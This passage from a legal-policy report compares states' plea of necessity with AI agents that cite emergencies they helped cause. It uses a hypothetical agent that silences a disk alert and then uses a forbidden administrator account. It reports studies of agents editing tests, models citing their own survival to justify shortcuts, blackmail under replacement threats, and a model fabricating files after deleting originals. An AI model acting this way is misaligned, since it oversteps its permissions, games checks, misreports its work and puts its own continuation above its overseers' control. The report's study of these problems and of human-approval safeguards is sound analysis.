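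In *Necessity 20 Years On*, Paddeu and Waibel (2022) make the more modest proposal that tribunals consider the situation as the state saw it, especially when assessing the peril and the alternatives. They argue that tribunals have judged emergencies with hindsight, demanded an unrealistic standard of proof for the peril, and applied an "only way" test that is virtually impossible to meet in a pandemic or financial crisis.

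Extending the advice to avoid hindsight to the question of contribution would help a government that had followed respectable forecasts, but only under a fault test. Hindsight is unfair when a tribunal asks what ministers should have known. It is often the best evidence of what caused a crisis, however, so a tribunal using the substantial-contribution test has good reason to rely on it. Avoiding hindsight therefore cannot solve the problem until tribunals decide whether fault matters.

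Paddeu and Waibel also observe that necessity has given states little relief, and that governments have begun to write exceptions into their investment treaties instead. This lets the parties decide what should happen to a state that contributed to its emergency. If the parties do not mention contribution, a tribunal may still read the bar into the exception, as the El Paso tribunal did.

### How criminal law separates the two acts

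A similar problem arises in criminal law when people cause the conditions of their own defence. Suppose a hiker carelessly lets a campfire spread towards a village, then burns a farmer's field to create a firebreak. The firebreak saves the village, but it would not have been needed if the hiker had been careful with his fire.

Paul Robinson, an American criminal-law scholar, proposed in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985) that causing an emergency should be judged separately from responding to it. The hiker keeps his defence for burning the field, because the law should encourage him to burn it at that moment. Prosecutors can still charge him for lighting the campfire, but the offence depends on his state of mind when he lit it. If he lit it as a pretext for destroying the field, he is guilty of destroying the field intentionally. If he was merely careless about the risk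 to other people's property, he is guilty only of an offence for which carelessness is enough.

The Model Penal Code, an influential American model statute, reaches some of the same results in a different way. Section 3.02(2) withdraws the defence from someone who was reckless or negligent in bringing about the emergency, but only for offences that require no more than recklessness or negligence. The hiker could not be convicted of intentionally destroying the field, but he could be convicted of negligently damaging it if the law recognised that offence. The subsection omits people who create the emergency on purpose, although they are the easiest to blame. It also attaches the hiker's guilt to burning the field, even though that act did more good than harm.

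The code's rule would work very differently if tribunals applied it to states. Criminal law has more and less serious offences for the same harm, so a careless person can lose the defence to one and keep it for another. A treaty breach has no such grades and requires no fault. The exporter breaks its promise by withholding the grain, whatever its state of mind. The code's rule would therefore deny the plea to every negligent state, making it an all-or-nothing negligence test.

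Robinson's approach suits states better because it allows the emergency measure and deals with the earlier mistake separately. But it requires the earlier conduct to have been wrongful, and selling surplus grain usually breaks no obligation. Where a treaty requires preparation, as the International Health Regulations do, a tribunal could hold the state responsible for failing to prepare while accepting its emergency measures. In other cases, a duty to compensate would have to replace punishment, and international law has not clearly established such a duty for careless policies that were lawful at the time.

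### Sharing the loss

Apportionment would let the state plead necessity but make it pay for the part of the loss that its own fault caused. Article 39 of the ILC's Articles, which reduces what a careless injured party recovers, offers a model that could be extended to the state pleading necessity.

Under the rule, a state that neglected its dykes could lawfully open a sluice to save a city if the city would have been in danger even without the neglect. If the neglect added a third of the water, the state would pay for about a third of the damage to its neighbour's farmland. The neighbour would recover less if it had carelessly cleared the forests that slowed the river. The rule would therefore resolve the question Robert Rosenstock raised in 1980 about an injured state that shares the blame.

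Manton comes close to this when he says that compensation should reflect the injured state's part in creating the emergency. He imagines a fire in one country that threatens a nuclear plant just across the border. If the first country will not put the fire out, its neighbour may have to enter and do it. He thinks the first country could reasonably bear some or all of its own losses from the intrusion, depending on how the fire started.

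Apportionment would also preserve the incentive to take the precaution in the numerical example. If only a careless state has to pay, the precaution is worthwhile for a state that would otherwise expect to pay more than 10 of the 60. Because skipping the precaution doubled the chance of a crisis, a tribunal might charge the state half the loss, or 30. The state's expected cost would then be 12 without the precaution and 8 with it.

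One objection is that the percentages would be arbitrary. Hydrologists may be able to attribute a third of a flood to one cause, but the economists in the Argentine cases could not agree whether domestic policy was a major or minor cause of the collapse. Tribunals do estimate how much investors contributed to their own losses. In 2012 the tribunal in Occidental v. Ecuador reduced an oil company's damages by 25 per cent because the company had transferred rights without the government's approval. No formula produces such a figure. But the present bar also requires a judgement about how much the state contributed, and a small disagreement about that can make the difference between full liability and none.

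Apportionment may also be too generous to the state pleading necessity. The neighbour with the flooded farmland would still bear two-thirds of the damage, although it had done nothing wrong and the other state had chosen to flood it. In 1980 Stephen Schwebel, an American member of the ILC, proposed that a state pleading necessity should always fully compensate an innocent state. The ILC did not adopt his clause, and Ago preferred to decide each case on its merits, with full compensation in some and none in others. Under Schwebel's rule, the invoking state would owe full compensation however much or little it had contributed to the emergency. Apportionment makes sense only if the injured state should sometimes bear part of a loss that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

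Money is also a poor remedy for some breaches. A state that returns refugees to a country where they face persecution cannot repair the harm by paying for a share of it. A government that deliberately creates an emergency should not be able to escape its treaty obligations by paying compensation, so even a system of apportionment would need a bar for deliberate conduct.

Tribunals would have trouble introducing the change on their own, because the bar in Article 25 is all or nothing. They could get part of the way by reading "contributed" narrowly and using the freedom Article 27 leaves them on compensation. But the injured state would be in a weaker position until someone fixed the amount, because it may take countermeasures only against a wrongful act, and the emergency measure is not wrongful if the plea succeeds. The exporter could admit a share of the blame, dispute the amount for years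 and refuse to go to court. This matters less in investment disputes, where the treaty usually lets the investor go to a tribunal that can set the amount.

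## An AI system that helped cause the emergency it cites

A tribunal judges a plea of necessity years after the emergency, with the help of witnesses and experts. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions, can break a rule and cite an emergency as its reason within seconds, often before anyone has looked at how the emergency arose. The agent may have helped to cause it. Whoever writes the agent's rules must decide, much as the ILC did in 1980, whether the agent's part in the emergency should rule out that excuse, and how large or blameworthy that part must be.

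### Necessity in writing about AI agents

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose that developers design agents to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal methods. They do not insist on perfect obedience to the law, partly because it is often hard to predict how a law will apply. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives an example closer to necessity. A self-driving car that never broke the speed limit, even in a medical emergency, would disrupt a practice that the public and lawmakers implicitly accept.

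O'Keefe et al. also want a way to tell whether an agent is trying in good faith to follow the law or rationalising. This is hard to judge in a self-made emergency, because the danger is real and the agent may sincerely believe its excuse.

*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) builds something like the plea of necessity into software. It simulates a small town in which language models control the pedestrians and a café catches fire. Before an agent crosses against a red light, it scores the legitimacy of doing so from 1 to 100. It considers whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is minimal, and whether a lawful action would achieve the same result. If the score is below the agent's threshold, the agent must obey the light.

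These questions resemble the peril and "only way" conditions of Article 25, but the check has no equivalent of the contribution bar. Its inputs are the type, distance and severity of each hazard, the agent's rules and a description of the agent's character. It has no input for who started the fire, so an arsonist would get the same score as the other customers. The threshold comes from the character description, so a risk-taking agent can excuse itself more easily than a cautious one.

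Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, considered whether a state could plead force majeure, another of the ILC's defences, when its weapons malfunction. In that situation, the state that deployed the system needs the defence. The research for this report found no work that applies Article 25(2)(b) to an AI agent, so the comparison below is this report's own.

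### A full disk

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain the servers that store its customers' orders. The company has told the agent not to use the administrator account, which can move or delete other teams' files. On Monday a monitoring program sends an alert that the disk will be full by Wednesday. The agent silences the alert so that it can finish a long job. On Wednesday the disk is ten minutes from full, and the company will lose any order that arrives once it fills. The agent logs in as administrator, clears some space, and reports that imminent data loss left it no choice.

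We assume that this was true by Wednesday and that the agent did no more than it had to. Silencing the alert used no disk space, but an engineer who saw the alert would have added storage on Monday afternoon, which would have prevented the emergency. ILC members chose the word "contributed" partly to cover failures of prevention like this one. The agent therefore loses its plea under the any-cause reading. It also loses under the substantial-contribution test, because its part was decisive.

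A fault test depends on what the agent could have foreseen. O'Keefe et al. suggest treating an AI system as "knowing" any information that someone has fed into it while it is working. The alert included the time when the disk would fill, so the agent had that information, and a careful engineer would have passed it on, which is enough for negligence. It might not be enough under Manton's narrower test, which requires intention or virtual certainty, because the agent may have had reason to expect somebody else to notice.

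The readings give different answers if the facts change. Suppose the agent passed the alert on and nobody acted, but the agent's own logs took up 5 of the disk's 1,000 gigabytes. If the disk was filling at 20 gigabytes an hour, the logs brought the crisis forward by fifteen minutes. Or suppose the agent installed a routine update, as the company had asked, and a hidden flaw in the update filled the disk within an hour. The agent's act was then the only cause within the company's systems, but no careful engineer would have expected the result.

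| The agent's part in the emergency | Any-cause reading | Substantial-contribution test | Fault test (negligence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It silenced the alert | Plea fails | Plea fails | Plea fails |
| Its logs filled 0.5 per cent of the disk | Plea fails | Plea survives | Plea survives |
| It installed an update with a hidden flaw | Plea fails | Plea fails | Plea survives |

The any-cause reading would defeat almost every plea of this kind, because nearly any agent that runs on a disk writes something to it. A company might want that result, but it would be more honest to forbid use of the administrator account without exception.

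The substantial-contribution test is easier to apply here than it was to Argentina, because an engineer can measure the gigabytes and look up who silenced the alert without deciding what the agent foresaw. The test works less well for the faulty update, where the company would distrust the agent for obeying a sensible instruction that a careful agent would also have obeyed.

A fault test avoids that result but needs better evidence. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and O'Keefe et al. think this text can help show what an agent knew. They also warn that the text may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so a lack of guilty thoughts is weak evidence of innocence. As a fallback for harmful acts generally, they suggest asking what a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected. Applied to the disk, this amounts to a negligence test.

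### Delay, other copies and the developer

An AI agent can contribute to an emergency by failing to act, for example by reading an alert on Monday and doing nothing until Wednesday. Unlike many omissions by states, this one is easy to date because the alert is timestamped. A company can decide in advance how long an agent may go without acting on a warning before the delay counts against the agent.

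Concealment is more serious than delay because an engineer may still see an unanswered alert, but silencing it removes that chance. If, as Lahmann argued, only the alternatives that remain at the last moment count, an agent can also satisfy the "only way" condition by hiding a problem until nobody has time to respond. The contribution bar would then be needed to defeat its plea.

A company may run the same model as fifty separate agents, which raises the question of whether one copy's contribution to an emergency counts against another. One copy might fill the disk with test data, and another, which looks after the disk, might then use the forbidden account, though it did nothing to cause the emergency. The law of state responsibility treats successive governments as one state, but those governments run the same country in turn, while two copies may share no memory and have no way to communicate.

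It seems sensible to count the conduct of copies that work for the same operator on connected tasks. Otherwise a group of agents could create an emergency together, and the one that contributed least could then break the rule. Under a fault test, the second copy might still be able to plead necessity if it could not have known what the first was doing. The operator should then ask why neither it nor its agents were keeping track. Counting every copy in the world would go too far, because at any given moment some copy of a popular model is probably helping to fill someone's disk.

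The developer may also have contributed to the emergency, by training the model in a way that encouraged it to suppress interruptions or by selling it with permission to silence alerts by default. If those choices counted as the agent's own contribution, hardly any agent could plead an emergency, because a developer's choices shape everything its agent does. A developer that knew about the problem and sold the agent anyway also accepted a risk, and the Danube judgment came close to treating that as a contribution.

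The developer's role in causing the emergency is a better reason to hold the developer liable than a basis for deciding what the agent may do. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that a California law, Assembly Bill 316, stops developers and users of an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

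O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a proposal to judge the conduct of the developer and the AI system together. The more reasonably the system had behaved, the less care the law would require of its developer. In the disk case the agent behaved carelessly, so its developer would have to meet a higher standard. This is closer to apportionment than to the contribution bar, because the agent's carelessness raises the standard for its developer without settling who is liable.

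### Rewards for solving problems

Developers train many agents by scoring their attempts at a task and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score counts solved problems, training can favour behaviour that creates problems to solve.

Suppose the company's agent earns one point for each storage emergency it resolves, and succeeds nine times in ten. If it passes alerts on promptly, there is one emergency a year, worth 0.9 points on average, but if it silences them there are ten, worth 9 points. Emergencies that end in lost data also rise tenfold, from one every ten years to one a year. If the agent silenced some alerts by chance and scored well afterwards, training would tend to make the behaviour more common, even if the agent never planned it.

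The company could build a contribution bar into the score by withholding the point whenever its auditors find that the agent had silenced the alert. If the auditors catch each case with probability *p*, silencing still earns 9 × (1 − *p*) points a year, which is more than 0.9 unless they catch at least nine cases in ten. Deducting points for each case caught would lower the detection rate the auditors need. The company could instead award points for weeks without an emergency, but then the agent would score better by hiding emergencies.

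In reward hacking, an agent exploits a loophole in its reward instead of doing the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 described this as one of the concrete problems of AI safety. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues formally defined a reward as hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward, meaning what the designer wanted. The storage score fits this definition, since the agent earns ten times as much while the company loses data more often.

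Two more recent works help explain how this could happen to a maintenance agent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes rewarding the wrong thing from leaving a loophole in the environment. The company has made both mistakes, because it rewards emergencies and lets the agent silence alerts, and correcting one would not correct the other. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that an agent's actions change its later inputs, which gives it repeated chances to exploit small flaws. After several months, a maintenance agent is working largely in conditions it helped create.

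There is good evidence that current agents exploit flawed tests. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks. Each came with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass them all. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would count as accepted only when every test passed. Ozer and Nti counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the bad one.

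Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. Two models that the researchers added later, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3, cheated in 100 and 69 per cent. (Claude helped to write the code for the study, and Ozer and Nti released their transcripts so that others could check the results.)

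But the agents exploited a contradiction that the researchers had written into the tasks. None of them created a problem to earn credit for solving it. The fear that agents will create emergencies therefore rests on the argument about incentives, supported by evidence that agents exploit other loopholes they find.

The transcripts are also relevant to the fault test. The agent recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in its reasoning in 97 per cent of the 467 cheating attempts, but explained it clearly in only 30 per cent of the final reports. A company that wants to know whether its agent foresaw an emergency should therefore read the reasoning as well as the report. This check is limited for GPT-5.6 and Gemini, which supply only a summary of their reasoning.

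### Emergencies that models have cited

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. According to Ozer and Nti, models took harmful actions such as blackmail when they faced replacement in a simulated workplace. The scenario created the threat and the models did not contribute to it, so the bar would not apply. A plea based on replacement should fail earlier, because Article 25 requires a peril to an essential interest, and a company that replaces its software is not obviously threatening one.

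Ozer and Nti's study found pleas of necessity in AI models' answers. They gave seven models workplace dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped or quietly using computing capacity that another team had reserved. The pressure ranged from none, through deadlines and repeated failure, to a threat of shutdown. Each model answered 100 dilemmas as itself and 100 after being told to assume human impulses, including a drive for self-preservation.

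When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut once in 700 dilemmas. With the human impulses they chose it 64 times, nearly all of them by DeepSeek and Qwen, and 94 per cent of these answers contained a defence of necessity. DeepSeek chose the shortcut in 25 per cent of dilemmas without pressure and 65 per cent under the threat of shutdown. Its stated justification for taking the other team's capacity was that "a one-day delay seems minor compared to my own survival".

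This result came largely from the instruction to imagine human fears, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would plead necessity unprompted. It does show that some models can readily produce the plea, and that a company should not treat a fluent account of an emergency as evidence that there was one.

The models' answers were also a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in its 200 dilemmas but cheated in most of the programming tasks. In those tasks the shutdown threat had no visible effect. Among the three original models that cheated, the cheating rate was 68 per cent without pressure and 67 per cent under the threat. It rose to 86 per cent when the prompt described the agent as having already failed repeatedly. That comparison was exploratory, and in the planned analysis the effect of pressure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple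 tests.

Repeated failure is still the kind of pressure most relevant to the contribution bar, because an agent whose trouble is its own failures has partly caused that trouble. The failures in the experiment were fictional and the tasks impossible, so no agent was to blame for its position. In ordinary work, an agent might fail through carelessness and then treat the resulting deadline pressure as a reason to cut corners.

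*Tmax* (2026) reports a case in which the agent did cause the loss. Its developers trained a small model, TMAX-9B, to operate a computer through its command line, and tested it on a standard set of tasks. One task was to extract figures from a set of financial documents, and the model accidentally deleted the originals. It noted in its reasoning that "the files are truly gone" and that the test probably checked only the final state. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice data by hand.

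The agent was the sole cause of the loss, so its plea of necessity would fail under both the any-cause reading and the substantial-contribution test. Under a fault test, the result would depend on whether the agent had been careless with the delete command, which the word "accidentally" does not settle. But as in the Danube case, the plea would fail even without a finding on contribution, because the false files protected nothing and the agent could have reported what had happened. The attempt scored zero. This is one incident involving a small model, but it shows an agent using damage it had caused to justify breaking the rules of its task.

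### When a human can approve the act

A strict bar could prevent an agent from stopping real harm. The company's customers would want the agent to save their orders regardless of who silenced the alert. Robinson answered the same objection in criminal law by allowing the emergency measure and judging the earlier carelessness separately.

With an agent, someone else can make the decision, so the bar can stop the agent from authorising itself and still leave a person free to approve the same act. On Wednesday the agent would call the engineer on duty, explain that it had silenced the alert and that the disk would be full in ten minutes, and ask to use the administrator account. If the engineer agreed within three minutes, the company would keep the orders without anyone relying on the agent's own judgement that the rule should not apply.

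The agent would have to disclose its part in the emergency, because otherwise the engineer would decide without an important fact. An engineer who knows about the silenced alert might still grant access, perhaps for only five minutes or while watching what the agent does, or might clear the space personally.

In Yehia and colleagues' simulation of a café fire, agents without the researchers' additions crossed against the light in only 12 per cent of their opportunities during the fire, and some queued at the signal. With the legitimacy check, the figure rose to 81 per cent, and the agents almost never broke unrelated rules. When the researchers removed the requirement that an agent obey if its score was too low, ordinary jaywalking under peer pressure rose from 4 to 39 per cent. An agent can therefore do harm by obeying too strictly, but loosening the rule causes problems even when there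 is no emergency.

The researchers then posted traffic officers who told people to wait throughout the fire. The agents there obeyed 94 per cent of the time, although their own scores would have allowed them to cross. A designer would want this if the officer can see a danger that the pedestrians cannot, but if the officer is wrong, the agents wait near a fire for no reason. These results come from GPT-4o, now an old model, in a single simulated town, but the difficulty would remain with a better model because the value of human approval depends on what the human knows.

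The bar is harder to defend when nobody can answer. Suppose the disk fills at three in the morning while the engineer is asleep. Losing the night's orders would cost the company $50,000, while a serious mistake with the administrator account would cost $1 million, so using the account is worthwhile only if the chance of such a mistake is below 5 per cent. The agent might estimate the chance at 1 per cent, but it has already misjudged one alert that week, so the company has little reason to rely on its estimate. An exception for unanswered calls would also reward an agent for raising problems when nobody is awake.

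The company can do better by deciding in advance which reversible steps the agent may take when a call goes unanswered. These could include compressing old logs or copying new orders to spare storage, but not using the administrator account. Because a person has already approved these steps, it no longer matters whether the agent helped cause the emergency. If the steps are not enough, the company loses $50,000 and learns that it should have approved more of them.

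A strict bar on pleading necessity is acceptable in a shop but not in a hospital. Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's power supply makes an innocent mistake, and the only way to keep the ventilators running is to use a control it isn't allowed to touch. A human could approve the act, but if no one answers, patients die under a strict bar because of an error that a careful engineer might have made.

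When lives are in danger, the hospital should let the agent act no matter who caused the emergency, but limit it to the smallest step that keeps people alive and require it to hand back control as soon as someone responds. The hospital can deal with the agent's mistake afterwards. Even this limited exception would give an agent some incentive to create such an emergency, so the hospital has to rely on keeping the agent away from systems it could use to create one.

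A clear rule can also reduce the need for emergency pleas. Ozer and Nti repeated their programming tasks with one added instruction, that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts, but a warning that a human auditor would review every change clearly reduced cheating in only two of them, GPT-5.6 and Kimi.

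The instruction both set a priority and gave the agent an honest way to fail, and the experiment does not show which mattered more. Nobody stood to lose anything if a test failed, so the result may not apply to an agent that is about to lose a night's orders. It still suggests that the company should tell its agent what to do when the disk is nearly full and the engineer is asleep, including that it may let the disk fill, because a bar on certain excuses leaves the agent to work this out for itself.

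### Where the comparison with states fails

A state whose plea of necessity fails is responsible for a wrongful act, but an AI agent whose plea fails has not broken any law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law imposes duties on persons and that AI agents are not persons, so they currently have no laws to follow. A contribution bar for agents would therefore be a rule that a company builds into its software or uses to review what the software did. A legislature could give agents legal duties, but it would then have to decide what happens when agents break them.

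AI agents are hard to sanction because they normally have no money of their own and may not respond to punishment. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) mentions disabling agents, confiscating their assets and modifying or destroying them, but warns that such sanctions are very difficult to design. O'Keefe and colleagues add that agents designed only to do what their users want would lack many of the reasons people have to obey the law, such as fear of prison or damage to their reputation. Sykes doubted that strict rules deter the officials who cause financial crises, and those officials, unlike AI agents, have careers to lose.

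The moral hazard therefore lies mainly with the companies. A developer or operator that saves money on testing and leaves its customers with the resulting losses is like a state that skips a precaution because its treaty partners will share the loss. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which critiques O'Keefe et al.'s proposal, quotes their view that agency law developed to stop those who employ agents from "unjustly benefitting" from harms that fall on others. A contribution bar on the agent does not reduce the moral hazard unless the company also has to pay.

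States are also formally equal, and neither party to a treaty can release itself. Hungary had no superior who could permit it to stop building, and its talks with Czechoslovakia failed. An AI agent can ask its operator, who made the rule and can usually waive it within a minute. The plea of necessity exists largely for cases in which a state cannot get consent in time, so an agent needs it much less often, and a stricter bar on pleading it does less harm.

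The last difference is that the company can change how its agent operates after a failure. A tribunal could order Argentina to pay, but it could not change how the next government would draw up its budget. Once the company has recovered its orders, it can remove the permission to silence alerts from the agent and every other copy it runs before another disk fills.
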